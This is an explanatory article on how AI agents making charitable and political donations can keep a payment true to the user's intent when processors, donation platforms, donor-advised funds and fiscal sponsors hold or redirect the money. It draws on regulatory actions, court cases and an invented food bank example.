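# Preserving user intent when AI agents make donations and payments through intermediaries

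## Who holds the money between a user and the intended recipient

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks for a user. Some agents now buy goods and book services, and they have begun to give to charity. The money seldom goes straight from the user to the intended recipient. A card processor, marketplace, donation platform or charitable fund receives it first, and some of these intermediaries may hold it for weeks, keep a share or send it to somebody else. Preserving the user's intent means making sure the payment still does what the user meant after it has passed through them.

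Such intermediaries are much older than AI, and people who shop or give online deal with them every day. But when an agent makes a donation, the user may see only a confirmation afterwards, and so never have the chance to notice the line on the donation form about where the money goes.

### From instruction to receipt

*AI shopping assistants*, a guide from the payments company Stripe, describes the usual steps when an agent makes a purchase. The user gives the agent a goal and some limits, such as a replacement air purifier filter for under $40, delivered by Thursday and from the same brand if possible. The agent searches, compares the results with those limits, asks the user for final approval and then buys.

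Mastercard's *The Rails for Agentic Commerce* describes the payment step. The user logs in to the platform that runs the agent and authorises the payment. The platform issues a token, a one-time or limited-use stand-in for the card, and the agent submits it at the checkout. The seller's processor turns the token back into card details, so the agent never handles the card number. Whichever body took the money then sends a receipt.

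AP2, a protocol for payments by agents, notes that older payment systems assume a person at a trusted screen, and that authorisation and liability both depend on that assumption. Tokens and logins partly address this by giving the seller some assurance that the card is good and that a user agreed to something, but they don't show the user who is behind the checkout.

The intended recipient is the charity, person or seller the user means to benefit or pay. The payee of record is the body that legally receives the payment. The two are usually the same in a shop but often differ for gifts. GoFundMe (2026), the American fundraising site, explained in a letter to state regulators that donations on many of its charity pages go to PayPal Giving Fund, a separate charity, which passes them on to the charity on the page "unless there is a problem sending the funds". Other charities on the site receive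 donations directly through a payment processor, and their pages don't include that wording. The difference can be hard to see because pages with different payees of record can have much the same layout.

### The kinds of intermediary

A card processor collects money from the payer's card and pays it out to the seller or charity. Under terms that Stripe (2026) updated in September, the company holds funds on the merchant's behalf, keeps any interest they earn, and may hold some in reserve to cover what the merchant might later owe. A delay at this stage mostly affects the merchant. This is because, according to the California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2021) for its rules on money transmission, the buyer has paid as soon as the processor has the money if the seller has appointed the processor in writing to collect for it and payment to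 the processor satisfies the buyer's obligation. Lawyers call such a processor an "agent of the payee", a term unrelated to AI agents. The rules count the activities of tax-exempt charities as services, so a charity's processor can have the same status.

A trade group of money transmitters objected that a buyer who pays now for later delivery can still lose money if the processor fails to settle and the seller then has no cash to deliver or refund. The department disagreed because the statute does not require simultaneous delivery and, in its view, the buyer bears no risk of loss when the conditions are met. The department is right about the debt, but the buyer could still pay and never receive the goods.

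A marketplace brings many sellers together on one site. The department worked through a chain that runs from customer to processor to marketplace to a second processor to merchant. A purchase through this chain may be two transactions, in which the customer pays the marketplace and the marketplace pays the merchant. In that case, the marketplace is the payee of record, even if the customer chose the merchant. If the only intermediaries are two processors in sequence, there is one transaction and the merchant is the payee.

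Donation platforms are websites that list charities and take gifts for them. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 488* (2021) makes a platform a trustee for charitable purposes. The platform must keep donations in an account separate from its own money, send them on promptly and not divert them. The statute also covers the "platform charity", a charity that collects gifts for itself through a platform while telling donors that it may grant the money to the charities listed there. A for-profit platform often works with such a charity, which may still have some choice over the gifts even though the platform must not divert them.

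A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity, known as the sponsor. According to the IRS, the American tax authority, the sponsor has legal control once the donor has given, and the donor keeps only the privilege of advising on grants. Many donors open such accounts deliberately, for instance at GoFundMe Giving Fund, whose *Program Guidelines* tell account holders that contributions are irrevocable and that they can only recommend where the money goes. Other donors use a donor-advised fund without intending to. PayPal Giving Fund's *Donation Delivery Policy* (2025) describes the fund as donor-advised and treats the donor's choice of charity as a recommendation, so anyone who gives through a GoFundMe page that uses PayPal Giving Fund has made a gift to a donor-advised fund.

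A fiscal sponsor is a charity that accepts donations for a project without its own charitable status, such as a neighbourhood group that cooks meals in a church kitchen. The sponsor owns the money, usually keeps a share for administration, and pays the project's bills or makes grants to it. It must ensure the money serves a charitable purpose, so it can withhold funds, or redirect them if the project collapses.

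A pooled fund combines gifts from many donors, and its managers decide how to spend the money. Disaster appeals often work this way. Nobody can trace a particular $100 to a particular grant, and a donor who pictured one local shelter as the beneficiary has no right to have the money sent there. Community foundations, which manage charitable money for a town or region, run many such funds. These foundations commonly reserve a variance power, which is a right to change the recipient or purpose a donor named. In *The PayPal Charitable Giving Fund Settlement and Variance Power*, the Council on Foundations notes that national standards for community foundations have long required them to disclose this power.

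A donation to a charity through PayPal Giving Fund is legally a gift to PayPal Giving Fund. In political giving, by contrast, a donor can earmark a contribution for a candidate and send it through an intermediary called a conduit. Under *Earmarked contributions* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the money counts throughout as the donor's own contribution to the candidate. If the conduit exercises any direction or control over the choice of candidate, the whole amount counts against its own contribution limit as well as the donor's. The conduit must forward the money within 10 calendar days, according to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) guide *Earmarked contributions* (2018). ActBlue, the main platform for Democratic donors, is a conduit. According to the FEC, it takes the funds from the card processor and sends them, less card processing fees, to each committee the donor designated.

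| Intermediary | Who owns the money meanwhile | May it redirect the money? |
|---|---|---|
| Card processor | It holds the money for the seller or charity, but controls any reserve | No, though it may deduct what the seller owes it |
| Marketplace | The marketplace, if it is the payee; otherwise it holds the money for the seller | Depends on the terms of sale |
| Donation platform | It holds the money in trust for charity, or never receives it | Not under California law, but a charity behind it may |
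| Donor-advised fund | The sponsor | Yes |
| Fiscal sponsor | The sponsor | Yes, within the charitable purpose of the gift |
| Pooled fund | The charity that runs the fund | Yes, within the fund's purpose |
| Political conduit | The money counts as the donor's contribution to the candidate | No; a conduit that steers the choice becomes a contributor |

### An invented example: $100 to the food bank

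Suppose a user tells an agent, "Give $100 to the food bank." The agent finds a page on a donation platform with the food bank's name at the top. The form adds a 15% tip for the platform unless the donor changes it, and a 3% card fee comes out of the gift. The agent enters $100 and pays. The user is charged $115, and $97 reaches the food bank some weeks later. The legal recipient of the gift is a fund, which could have chosen another charity.

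The example is invented, but its parts closely resemble real cases. In March 2026, a group of state attorneys general and charity regulators wrote to GoFundMe about pages it had made for charities without their consent (State Attorneys General, 2026). They cited public reports of a default tip of about 16.5% and complained that some pages did not clearly disclose the donor-advised fund. GoFundMe replied that its disclosures are clear, that the tip is listed separately, and that donors can set it to zero. GoFundMe's transaction fee is 2.2% plus 30 cents, or $2.50 on a $100 gift.

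An intent mismatch is a difference between what the user meant a payment to do and what it will do. The food bank gift can go wrong in five ways.

The amount is the easiest to check. "Give $100" has at least two sensible readings. If the user meant a charge of $100, the agent should have set the tip to zero, and $97 would arrive. If the user meant the food bank to have $100, the gift had to be $103.09, again with no tip. A charge of $115 fits neither reading, and nearly 16% of it went somewhere other than the food bank. Legal notices would have revealed only part of this. The California Legislature requires platforms to disclose fees and other amounts before a donor completes a gift, but exempts digital payment processing fees, so the $15 falls under that rule and the $3 may not. (A separate provision forbids fundraisers to suggest that a charity will receive more than the estimated net proceeds.)

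The recipient differs too, since the user named a food bank and the gift went to a fund. The money usually reaches the chosen charity. When it cannot, PayPal Giving Fund asks the donor to recommend another charity where possible, and otherwise chooses one itself. A misleading form can also direct the donor to the wrong recipient before the payment is made. ActBlue's *Reinforcing Trust* (2026) acknowledges that forms headed with a candidate's name sometimes belong to a political action committee or other outside group. ActBlue now puts a badge on forms that benefit a verified candidate committee, but only donors with a saved ActBlue account see it.

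Even the right charity may use a gift for something other than what the user intended. If the user wanted to fund the food bank's school-holiday meals but the form had no place to say so, the gift goes into general funds. Redirecting a gift to another charity may also change its purpose. The fund gives the example of a gift to a local education charity that it cannot pay. It would typically reassign that gift to a national education charity. A food bank gift reassigned this way might go to a national hunger charity, which would serve the same cause but not help the user's neighbours.

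When a charity receives a gift depends on the intermediary's payout schedule. PayPal Giving Fund pays charities within 15 to 45 days of receiving the money in nearly all cases. Pledgeling's *Important Information for Charity Donors* describes a foundation that generally pays within 15 days of the end of the month in which it receives the gift. On PayPal Giving Fund's schedule, a gift made on 20 November for Thanksgiving dinners would reach the charity between 5 December and 4 January. The receipt would still show the November date, because that is when the fund received the gift, so the user's records would not show the delay.

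Finally, the user accepts the intermediary's terms by paying. PayPal Giving Fund treats gifts as final and refunds them only in exceptional circumstances. Under ActBlue's terms of service (2024), the company refunds a contribution only if it still has the money or can recover it from the recipient. The same terms prohibit automated access without written permission, except for search-engine indexing. On a plain reading, that prohibition covers an AI agent filling in a donation form, so a user could break the contract without ever having seen it.

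Carrying out a payment as the user intended involves three tasks. One is detecting, before the money moves, that the payment will do something else. The food bank's page shows the tip plainly, but the fund's power to choose another charity may be in a linked policy, so an agent could easily notice the tip and miss that power.

Disclosure to the user has to come before payment to be of much use, because the gift is irrevocable. Users may not realise there is anything to disclose. In a survey summarised in BBB Give.org's *Wise Giving Wednesday*, 45% of Gen Z respondents believed that charities create and manage their own pages on giving platforms, and another 32% thought that platforms create the pages but charities can edit them.

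Asking means getting the user's decision on something the instruction does not settle. The user never mentioned a tip, so an agent could reasonably set it to zero without asking and report the change. The agent should ask about the fund, though, because no setting on the page removes it and the user might rather give through the food bank's own website.

How much of this work the agent should do depends on what one thinks keeps a payment faithful to the user's intent, and there are five main views. Charitable sponsors think the fund or sponsor should keep the final say, because it is legally responsible for what happens to charitable money. Charity regulators want the donor to consent to where the gift goes and the charity to consent to the use of its name. The payments industry relies on a signed mandate, a cryptographic record of what the user authorised the agent to buy or pay. Makers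 of approval-based products require a person to approve every payment. Advocates of a duty of loyalty want the agent to owe the user a duty like the one a lawyer owes a client, so that it must serve the user's interests even where the instructions don't cover a situation.

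## The view that the fund or sponsor should keep the final say

Charitable sponsors held more than $327 billion in nearly 3.6 million donor-advised fund accounts in 2024, according to National Philanthropic Trust figures cited by the Illinois Attorney General. Donors can only advise on how this money is used. Sponsors have both legal and practical reasons for keeping the final say. Donors can claim a tax deduction as soon as they give because they have given the money away for good, and the charity that now owns it has to answer for where it goes.

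### Why the deduction depends on the sponsor's control

A donor who puts $10,000 into a donor-advised fund in December can usually deduct it for that year, even if the sponsor makes no grant until much later, because the gift is complete when the sponsor receives it.

Section 4966(d)(2) of the Internal Revenue Code, reproduced in Justia's *2015 US Code* (2015), defines a donor-advised fund as an account that the sponsor owns and controls, that the sponsor identifies separately by its donor or donors, and whose donor has or reasonably expects "advisory privileges" over how the sponsor distributes or invests the money. Section 170(f)(18) requires a donor claiming a deduction for a contribution to have a written acknowledgement that the sponsor has "exclusive legal control over the contributed assets", wording given in the Council on Foundations' *Substantiating Contributions to Donor-Advised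 Funds*.

Kevin and Patricia Keefer lost a $1.257 million deduction for giving a 4% partnership interest to a donor-advised fund because the sponsor's letter left out this statement. Their gift agreement gave the sponsor ultimate authority over the assets, but a federal court in Texas refused to read the two documents together, according to Nonprofit Issues' *Court Denies Deduction for DAF Gift For Lack of Adequate Acknowledgement*.

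If a donor could bind the sponsor to pay a particular food bank, the sponsor would not have exclusive control and could not truthfully sign the acknowledgement. It would also be liable for choices it could not refuse. Section 4966, reproduced in GovInfo's *Subchapter G—Donor Advised Funds* (2023), imposes on the sponsor a 20% tax on improper distributions, such as a grant to an individual.

The law leaves some room for commitment. An account that pays only one identified organisation falls outside the definition of a donor-advised fund. In 2023 the Treasury proposed regulations that would spell out this exception and others, but the Treasury and the IRS had not finalised them as of May 2026, according to the Council on Foundations' *Proposed Rule*.

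The tax argument explains why a sponsor needs control once it has the money, but not why the money should go through a sponsor at all. A food bank with charitable status can take a deductible gift directly, and a user who never claims a deduction gains nothing from the sponsor's acknowledgement.

### Variance power and gifts that outlive their purpose

Community foundations want discretion for a different reason. They may hold a gift for decades, and a fund for a polio ward can outlast the need for one. A charity without the power to change a gift's purpose may have to ask a court to change it under the doctrine of cy pres.

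Treasury Regulation 1.170A-9(f)(11) lets a community trust count as one charity for tax purposes instead of a collection of separate funds. To qualify, its governing body must have the power to modify a donor's restriction if it becomes unnecessary, impossible to fulfil, or inconsistent with the charitable needs of the community or area. The governing body decides this in its "sole judgment", according to the regulation's text in a 1977 IRS ruling.

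The Long Island Community Foundation's *Templates for Flexibility* explains that, in exchange, the foundation can file one information return for all its funds, which lowers its costs, and avoid the annual distribution requirements that apply to private foundations.

A mismatch with local needs is the broadest of the three grounds, because it can apply even when the named charity is still open and wants the money. Still, the regulation lists the reasons the governing body can rely on. The definition of a donor-advised fund has no such list, because the donor's choice of charity is only advice. Sponsors can therefore have wide discretion without calling it variance power, and an agent that searches a fund's terms for "variance power" could miss that discretion.

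### Why fiscal sponsors must keep discretion

Fiscal sponsors have a stronger claim to the final say, because without them a gift to a project with no charitable status would not be deductible. *Setting the record straight* (Alicia Lara and Hoffman, 2026) counts 415 sponsors with more than 20,000 projects across the United States and Canada.

Nonprofit Brief's *Who Owns the Money in a Fiscally Sponsored Project?* (2026) describes two common arrangements. In comprehensive sponsorship, known as Model A, the project is legally part of the sponsor, which owns everything the project raises. In a pre-approved grant relationship, known as Model C, a separate group runs the project, and the sponsor owns the money until it grants it to that group.

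Revenue Ruling 68-489 allows a charity to fund a group that is not tax-exempt without endangering its own exemption. The charity must keep control and discretion over the money, keep records showing that the group used it for charitable purposes, and limit its grants to specific projects that further the charity's own purposes. Whether the donor can deduct the gift depends separately on whether the sponsor really controls the charitable use or passes the money to a recipient the donor chose. If it only passes the money on, the donor has in effect given to the project, and the deduction is at risk.

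A sponsor that controls the money is still bound by its promises. If a neighbourhood kitchen's donation page says that gifts will pay for its meals, the sponsor may have to treat the money as a restricted fund, which it cannot lawfully divert. Without such a promise, a budget line with the kitchen's name on it gives no legal protection. The sponsor may keep its fee if that is consistent with what it told donors. Because the page's wording at the time of the gift can matter later, an agent can save a copy.

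### What happens when the chosen charity cannot take the money

Even a sponsor that wants to follow every recommendation will sometimes be unable to. Charities close or merge, and some lose their tax-exempt status. The IRS automatically revokes it after three consecutive years without an annual filing, a rule mentioned in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donors Say They Were Ghosted by a $10 Billion DAF* (2025). Other charities never answer the fund's messages or supply the bank details it needs. A fund that could not choose another charity would have to hold the money indefinitely or try to return it to donors who might have moved, changed cards or already claimed a deduction.

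Pooling small gifts can also reduce costs. If 400 people each give $5 to an animal shelter, a fund can check the shelter once and send it $2,000 in one transfer. This also helps when an agent makes many small gifts, as it might if a user asks it to round up every purchase and donate the change. But the gifts have to wait until the fund sends the batch, and the shelter could close in the meantime.

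These reasons support letting the fund or sponsor choose another charity when a payment fails, ideally after asking the donor, as PayPal Giving Fund does where possible. But sponsors have also used their discretion to refuse charities that were open, verified and ready to take the money, and these reasons don't support that.

### Refusing a charity that wants the money

On 21 April 2026, a federal grand jury in Alabama indicted the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), a civil rights charity, on 11 counts, including wire fraud. The charges appear to concern its payments to informants inside extremist groups. Three large sponsors, Fidelity Charitable, Vanguard Charitable and DAFGiving360, then stopped grants to the SPLC, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *DAFs and Southern Poverty Law Center*. Fidelity Charitable told a donor that the SPLC was "not an eligible grant recipient during the ongoing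 investigation". Vanguard Charitable said the alleged activities might cast doubt on whether the SPLC could fulfil its charitable purpose.

The San Francisco Foundation, which also runs donor-advised funds, continued to allow the grants. Its chief executive, Fred Blackwell, argued that the other sponsors were punishing a charity before any court had weighed the facts. Sixteen state attorneys general also objected in a joint letter, *Donor-Advised Fund Restrictions Affecting Southern Poverty Law Center* (2026), published by the Minnesota Attorney General. They called the indictment politically motivated and urged the sponsors to reconsider policies that "would undermine donor intent". They were also concerned that the sponsors had not disclosed which other charities they had paused grants to.

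A sponsor has good reason to look closely at a charity charged with fraud. The Illinois Attorney General, who signed the letter, accepts that sponsors should weigh the risk but objects to cutting a charity off automatically. I think it is harder for the sponsors to justify that donors with the same wish got different results depending on where they had opened an account. When a sponsor refuses a grant, the money stays in the account. The donor can recommend another charity but cannot take the money back and give it to the SPLC directly.

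### What donors can enforce in court

*Fairbairn v. Fidelity Investments Charitable Gift Fund* (2021) tested how much a donor's advice counts after the gift. A federal magistrate judge in California wrote the opinion after a seven-day trial, and GiftLaw Pro's *Fairbairn* reproduces it.

Emily and Malcolm Fairbairn, former hedge fund managers, expected a very large tax bill for 2017. On 28 and 29 December, they gave Fidelity Charitable about 1.93 million shares in Energous, a small wireless-charging company whose share price had just soared. Fidelity Charitable sold them all in about two and a half hours on the afternoon of 29 December, for roughly $44 million. The average price was about 30% below the previous day's close. The couple said Fidelity Charitable's handling of the sale had reduced their gift by about $9.6 million and their tax deduction by about $3.3 million, according to Bloomberg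 Tax's *Fidelity Wins Battle Over Donated Stock, Alleged Tax Losses* (2021).

They alleged that a Fidelity representative had made four promises: to sell no more than 10% of the stock's daily trading volume, to use sophisticated trading methods, to let them advise on a minimum price, and to sell nothing until the new year. The court found that he had made only the promise about volume, and that Fidelity Charitable had kept it, since its sales came to 6.7% of the day's trading. The couple had no record written at the time of the alleged promises about price and timing. Emily had an email from that February explaining that the fund sold shares automatically on arrival, and the fund's published policy was similar.

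The couple also argued that the sale was negligent. The court did not decide whether Fidelity Charitable owed them a duty of care, because it found that the fund had not breached any duty it might have owed. Fidelity Charitable owned the shares, so it was the client in its dealings with the traders. One of the couple's experts had wrongly assumed that Fidelity was selling shares for clients who still owned them. The court accepted that the sale had probably pushed the price down and that the fund might, with hindsight, have handled it differently, but neither point was enough for the couple to win.

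Malcolm had little room to set conditions on the gift. The day before the sale, he asked whether the fund could lend the shares out after the gift, and the representative warned that this might count as attaching strings. Malcolm answered, "No conditions." He wanted the transfer done before the end of the year.

Sponsors can still be held to their promises. The lawyer Richard Fox explains that, in an earlier ruling in the same case, the court held that a sponsor's legal control does not defeat a claim that it made false promises. But donors may not always get to trial. According to Fox, another donor's suit, *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, failed in June 2021 because the donor had no standing to sue, so the court never considered the merits.

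*Fairbairn* was about the sale of shares, not the choice of charity, so it is only indirect evidence about redirection. Still, a donor who complained that a fund had chosen another charity would probably need a specific promise and good proof. An agent could help by keeping the fund's terms and any messages it relied on. The Fairbairns had less evidence than that for most of their claims.

### When the body holding the money fails

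Giving an intermediary control of a gift also puts the gift at risk if the intermediary fails. Flipcause, a for-profit donation platform in Oakland, California, told small charities that "your money and your data always belong to you", according to Nonprofit Quarterly. Complaints about late payments grew through 2025, and in November the state ordered the company to stop operating. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Warns Fundraising Platform Flipcause to Immediately Stop Its Operations* (2025) put the delayed donations at about $500,000. Five weeks after the order, Flipcause filed for bankruptcy. It owed more than $29 million to over 3,200 organisations, mostly charities, and had $70,000 in its business checking account. In the months before the filing, executives had moved more than $3.8 million to themselves, relatives, other insiders and businesses they controlled.

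At a bankruptcy hearing, a judge asked Flipcause's executive chairman, Emerson Ravyn, whether people who gave through a charity's Flipcause page were making a payment to Flipcause. Ravyn said yes. The bankruptcy filing lists the charities as unsecured creditors, who are paid after the lawyers, the administrators and the secured lenders. Oakland Voices' *Flipcause may be liquidated. Lawsuits could shape what's recovered* reports that a buyer paid $400,000 for the platform in March 2026, while the trustee estimated the claims ranking ahead of the charities at about $2.5 million to $3.6 million. The trustee had also reached a settlement with Stripe, the platform's payment processor, that would bring in about $550,000. *Flipcause Converted To Chapter 7 After Sale, Creditor Deal* (Geoghegan, 2026) reports that the judge agreed to move the case into liquidation on 28 April.

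Flipcause failed despite California's rules on separate accounts and prompt payment. Charitable sponsors could fairly reply that Flipcause was a business with no charitable mission, and that its collapse is a reason to have a charity own the money. But charities have failed in similar ways.

The Federation of Neighborhood Centers, a fiscal sponsor in Philadelphia, lost more than $400,000, according to WHYY's *‘We have to save ourselves’*. Thaddeus Squire, whose organisation is helping it wind down, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that for years the federation had used one group's money to pay for another. "Money that was borrowed was not put back," he said. Demir Moore, the federation's new chief executive, blamed a "lapse of management" and denied any embezzlement. The federation has started raising relief money for the groups, but Moore could not say when it would be available.

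The SDG Impact Fund, a donor-advised fund sponsor in Georgia, is a more direct test of the sponsors' view. It reported more than $10 billion in assets, largely from non-cash gifts such as cryptocurrency, but granted $8.5 million in 2022, or about 0.1% of assets. Donor-advised funds have historically paid out more than 20% a year. Jon Ruth, who advised on one account, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he had asked the fund to grant less than $10,000 to solar projects in Tanzania. He waited more than six weeks for a reply, and the fund never made the grants.

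In June 2026, Georgia's Secretary of State barred the fund from operating as a charity in the state and imposed a $100,000 penalty. The order alleges that donors' money paid for private school tuition, luxury purchases and family travel, according to WBHF. The order became final because nobody requested a hearing, so no court has tested the allegations. Anthony Suber, the chief executive, defended the fund's practices in a written statement that noted its final authority over grants and investments. He is right about the law, but that is little help to a donor who says the $1.9 million he gave for a church and monastery never reached them.

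These cases don't show how often sponsors fail, and a charity that receives a gift directly can fail too. But an intermediary adds another organisation that could run out of money while it holds the gift. Donors also have few ways to intervene. A state attorney general can enforce a restriction on a gift, but Nonprofit Brief points out that a project cannot force the attorney general to act, and that a valid claim may be worth little if the sponsor is insolvent.

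### Lawful redirection and the user's intent

Suppose the food bank from the earlier example closes after the agent has paid, and the fund reassigns the gift to a national hunger charity. The fund has acted within its rights, but the gift may no longer do what the user intended.

An agent can't solve this by wording the instruction more firmly, because a sponsor can't accept a binding instruction without undermining its control. The agent can look for a way to give directly to the food bank, which removes the fund's discretion. The gift can still be deductible if the food bank has charitable status. If a project doesn't have that status, a deductible gift has to go through a sponsor, so the agent should check what the sponsor promises about the project's money.

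If the user still wants to give through a fund, the agent should record the payment as a gift to the fund with a recommendation for the food bank. The entry "Paid $100 to the food bank" would be false on the day of the payment and might never become true.

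## The view that the donor and the named charity must both consent

A donor who gives on a page headed with a food bank's name usually means to give to the food bank, even if a fund legally controls the money. State charity regulators therefore want both the donor and the charity to agree to the gift. The charity should consent before anyone raises money in its name. The donor should know before paying who will receive the gift, and should hear if the money later goes elsewhere.

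Charities have their own reasons to want their consent required. In the Alaska Department of Law's *Attorney General Stephen Cox Sues FinTech Companies for Impersonating Alaska Nonprofits’ Identities* (2026), the state argues that an unauthorised donation page may charge fees, show outdated information, compete with the charity's own appeals and keep the charity from learning who gave. Laurie Wolf, who heads an association of Alaska nonprofits called the Foraker Group, worries that donors who never get a thank-you will become angry with the charity, according to KYUK's *Alaska accuses crowdfunding websites of violating law*.

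Either the donor or the charity can consent without the other doing so. A charity can approve a donation page with a tip box that most donors overlook, and a donor can knowingly give to a fund that lists a charity against its wishes. The donor's consent bears more directly on intent, while the charity's matters to the donor mainly because a charity that has signed up can check its description on the page and often gets its money sooner.

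### PayPal Giving Fund and the charities that never enrolled

PayPal Giving Fund used to make grants only to charities that had enrolled with it, held a PayPal account and passed its checks. For its 2016 giving campaign, the fund used a list from the charity-data organisation Guidestar to add charities that had never enrolled, according to the law firm Carter Ledyard & Milburn. If a charity failed the checks, the fund sent the gift to a comparable one.

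According to the Ohio Attorney General, the fund sometimes did this without telling the donor, and it did not make clear that charities with PayPal accounts could receive donations faster. A donor choosing between two food banks on the site could not easily tell that one would get the money sooner, or that the other might never get it. Regulators from 23 states began an inquiry, and the fund took the unenrolled charities off its site in spring 2017.

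In January 2020, the fund settled with 22 states and the District of Columbia. It agreed to make "unavoidable and prominent" disclosures, a phrase that the settlement defines by position. The information has to be on a page that every donor must open before giving, right beside a field or button that every donor must use. An optional pop-up or a linked page does not count. The disclosures have to cover four points:

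- the donor is giving to PayPal Giving Fund and not to the chosen charity
- what fees the fund charges, if any
- when the charity can expect the money
- when the fund may send the money to a comparable charity instead

The fund also agreed to notify donors whenever it redirects a gift, to label each charity as enrolled or unenrolled and explain the difference, and to give the states biannual data on redirected grants. It paid $200,000 to the National Association of Attorneys General for a fund that supports charity enforcement and training, and none of the money went to the donors whose gifts it had redirected.

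The states let the fund keep its power to choose another charity and asked only that donors know about it. They accepted the sponsors' view that somebody has to decide what happens when a payment fails.

### GoFundMe's 1.4 million pages

GoFundMe did much the same on a larger scale in October 2025, when it used public data to create donation pages for about 1.4 million American charities without asking them. Joni Smith, the president of a small charity called the American Literacy Corporation, learned about its page from a television report. The page included the charity's tax identification number. She asked GoFundMe to remove the page, but it was still up a week later (Sierra, 2025, *GoFundMe takes responsibility for creating pages without nonprofits' consent*).

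By 29 October, GoFundMe had apologised for "missing the mark" and promised that only charities that opted in and verified their identity would have a public page. It said it would remove the unclaimed pages and, by default, stop optimising pages to rank higher in search results. It kept a basic directory of charities, from which people can still start fundraisers. When a charity worker asked what would happen to organisations that had claimed their pages only out of fear of losing control of them, GoFundMe answered that they could unpublish the pages through its website.

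Sierra found a default tip of 16.5%, though users reported that the figure varied. The donor pays the tip on top of the gift, while the transaction fee comes out of the gift. On a $100 gift with the default tip, the donor pays $116.50 and the charity gets $97.50. GoFundMe receives the other $19, part of which covers card processing.

The multistate letter of 3 March 2026 has 23 signatories from 21 states. Nineteen are attorneys general and four are other state officials, so The NonProfit Times' *Alaska Sues 6 Crowdsourcing Fundraising Platforms* is slightly wrong to count 23 attorneys general. Besides the default tip and the unclear disclosure of the donor-advised fund, the signatories cited reports that GoFundMe's pages had wrong names, logos and charitable purposes. They thought the design probably made donors believe that the charities ran the pages. They also worried that the pages had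 appeared above the charities' own in search results, which could have diverted donors and people looking for a charity's help.

The signatories relied heavily on public reports and wrote that these practices "could violate" state laws. They were more confident that a page that may lead donors to believe a charity runs it "likely violates" state laws against deceptive advertising or solicitation. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison demands GoFundMe prove removal of all imposter web pages* (2026) says outright that GoFundMe's solicitations contained deceptive and misleading statements.

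The states gave GoFundMe 14 days to prove that it had removed the pages and now obtained consent first. They also wanted it to prominently disclose the legal recipient of each gift, the role of any donor-advised fund, and every fee or tip, and to review whether the tips should go to the charities. According to McNamara (2026), in *Oregon Charities Challenge GoFundMe Pages They Say Diverted Donations Meant for Them*, GoFundMe refused to redirect the tips, arguing that they are optional and transparent and spare charities a separate platform fee. That argument is fair for donors who chose to tip, but it doesn't account for those who never noticed the default tip.

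Charities have also sued GoFundMe in a proposed class action in federal court in Oregon. They allege that the pages misled donors, diverted gifts and harmed the charities' own fundraising. The court scheduled oral argument for 27 October 2026.

### Alaska's six lawsuits

Alaska did not sign the letter, partly because its officials thought it was too weak. On 10 March 2026, the state filed separate suits in Anchorage Superior Court against GoFundMe, PayPal, JustGiving, Network for Good, the charity-rating site Charity Navigator, and Pledgeling Technologies, which runs Pledge. It accused each of breaking the Charitable Solicitations Act thousands of times. The act forbids using a charity's name or symbol without permission. It dates from 1993, when legislators were concerned about telephone fundraisers, and does not mention internet donations. The state also relies on its consumer protection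 law.

Alaska wants the court to order the platforms to take down the unauthorised pages and immediately pay the charities any donations the platforms still hold. It also seeks penalties of $1,000 to $25,000 per violation. The state says GoFundMe may have made up to 5,000 Alaska pages. That would cover most of the state's nonprofits, which the Foraker Group's *Alaska Attorney General Sues Crowdfunding Platforms* (2026) puts at 5,700. If the court counted each of those 5,000 pages as one violation, GoFundMe alone would owe at least $5 million.

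According to the complaints, many of the platforms put donations in a third party's account and released them only to charities that claimed them. GoFundMe had told Sierra that gifts went to the charity whether or not it had claimed its page. To test the platforms, the Foraker Group had an employee donate to the group through several of them. In multiple cases the money took weeks to arrive, and sometimes the platform concealed the donor's identity. The test covered one charity that was watching for the gifts, so it is little evidence of how often money fails to reach charities that aren't watching.

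GoFundMe said it had already made its pages opt-in. Charity Navigator, whose Alaska pages were still up on the day of the filing, said it complied with the law, according to the newsletter Wyde. The other four did not respond to the trade magazine NonProfit PRO, which published *Alaska Sues 6 Fundraising Platforms Over Unauthorized Nonprofit Donation Pages*. The case was still under way in late April.

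### The case for open listings

GoFundMe defends the pages by saying they help donors discover causes and help charities reach new supporters. This argument is strongest for small charities with no fundraising staff. If a platform lists only charities that sign up, a volunteer-run kitchen that has never heard of the platform will not appear, and a donor searching for a local food charity will find a bigger one instead.

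The remains of Typhoon Halong devastated parts of western Alaska in autumn 2025. People elsewhere who wanted to help did not know the local charities, so many gave through links they found in search results. Wolf cites these gifts as a reason to require consent, because some may never have reached the charities. But open listings are supposed to serve donors like these, and some might have given nothing without the listings.

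How much open listings help a charity depends on how much new money they bring in. A page that outranks the charity's own site in search results will mostly collect gifts the charity would have received anyway, minus the platform's fee. GoFundMe's statement to The NonProfit Times gives no figures for new donations. In any case, a platform can help donors find a charity without handling their money, by listing the charity and linking to the charity's donation page.

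### What California requires

California has tried to accommodate both sides. AB 488, the 2021 law that makes donation platforms trustees for charitable purposes, took effect in 2023, and the Attorney General issued detailed regulations in March 2024. Jacqui Irwin, the legislator who wrote the law, said it helped charities regain control of their fundraising and reputation, according to CalMatters. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act* (2026) notes that PayPal also supported it.

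**Consent.** A platform generally needs a charity's written consent before it uses the charity's name to solicit gifts. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *§ 12599.9*, it can list the charity without consent if it meets four conditions:

- It shows only certain public information, such as the charity's name, address, tax number and tax returns. The statute's list does not include logos.
- It tells donors conspicuously, before they finish, that the charity has not consented.
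- It removes the charity within three business days of verifying a request to do so.
- It does not make the charity agree to solicitations as a condition of accepting a donation.

When a charity consents, the California Attorney General's regulations require the agreement to name each platform and state its total fees and its timetable for sending money. The charity must also be able to review what the page says about it. But the regulations do not count tips as fees, so the agreement could omit a 16.5% default tip.

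Before the donor pays, the platform must tell them which body will receive the gift, why the named charity might not get it, the longest it could take to arrive, what fees the platform adds or deducts, and whether the gift is tax-deductible. These disclosures must be conspicuous, which the regulations define as "difficult to miss". The platform can put the reasons for non-delivery, the explanation of the timetable and the fees behind a link if the link is also conspicuous.

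If the platform has a box where donors can say how the charity should use a gift, it must also disclose that the charity may ignore these instructions. It can omit this warning if the charity has consented to the solicitation and either approved the purpose or agreed to follow donors' wishes. So a user who wants to fund a food bank's school-holiday meals has a practical reason to prefer a page the food bank has approved.

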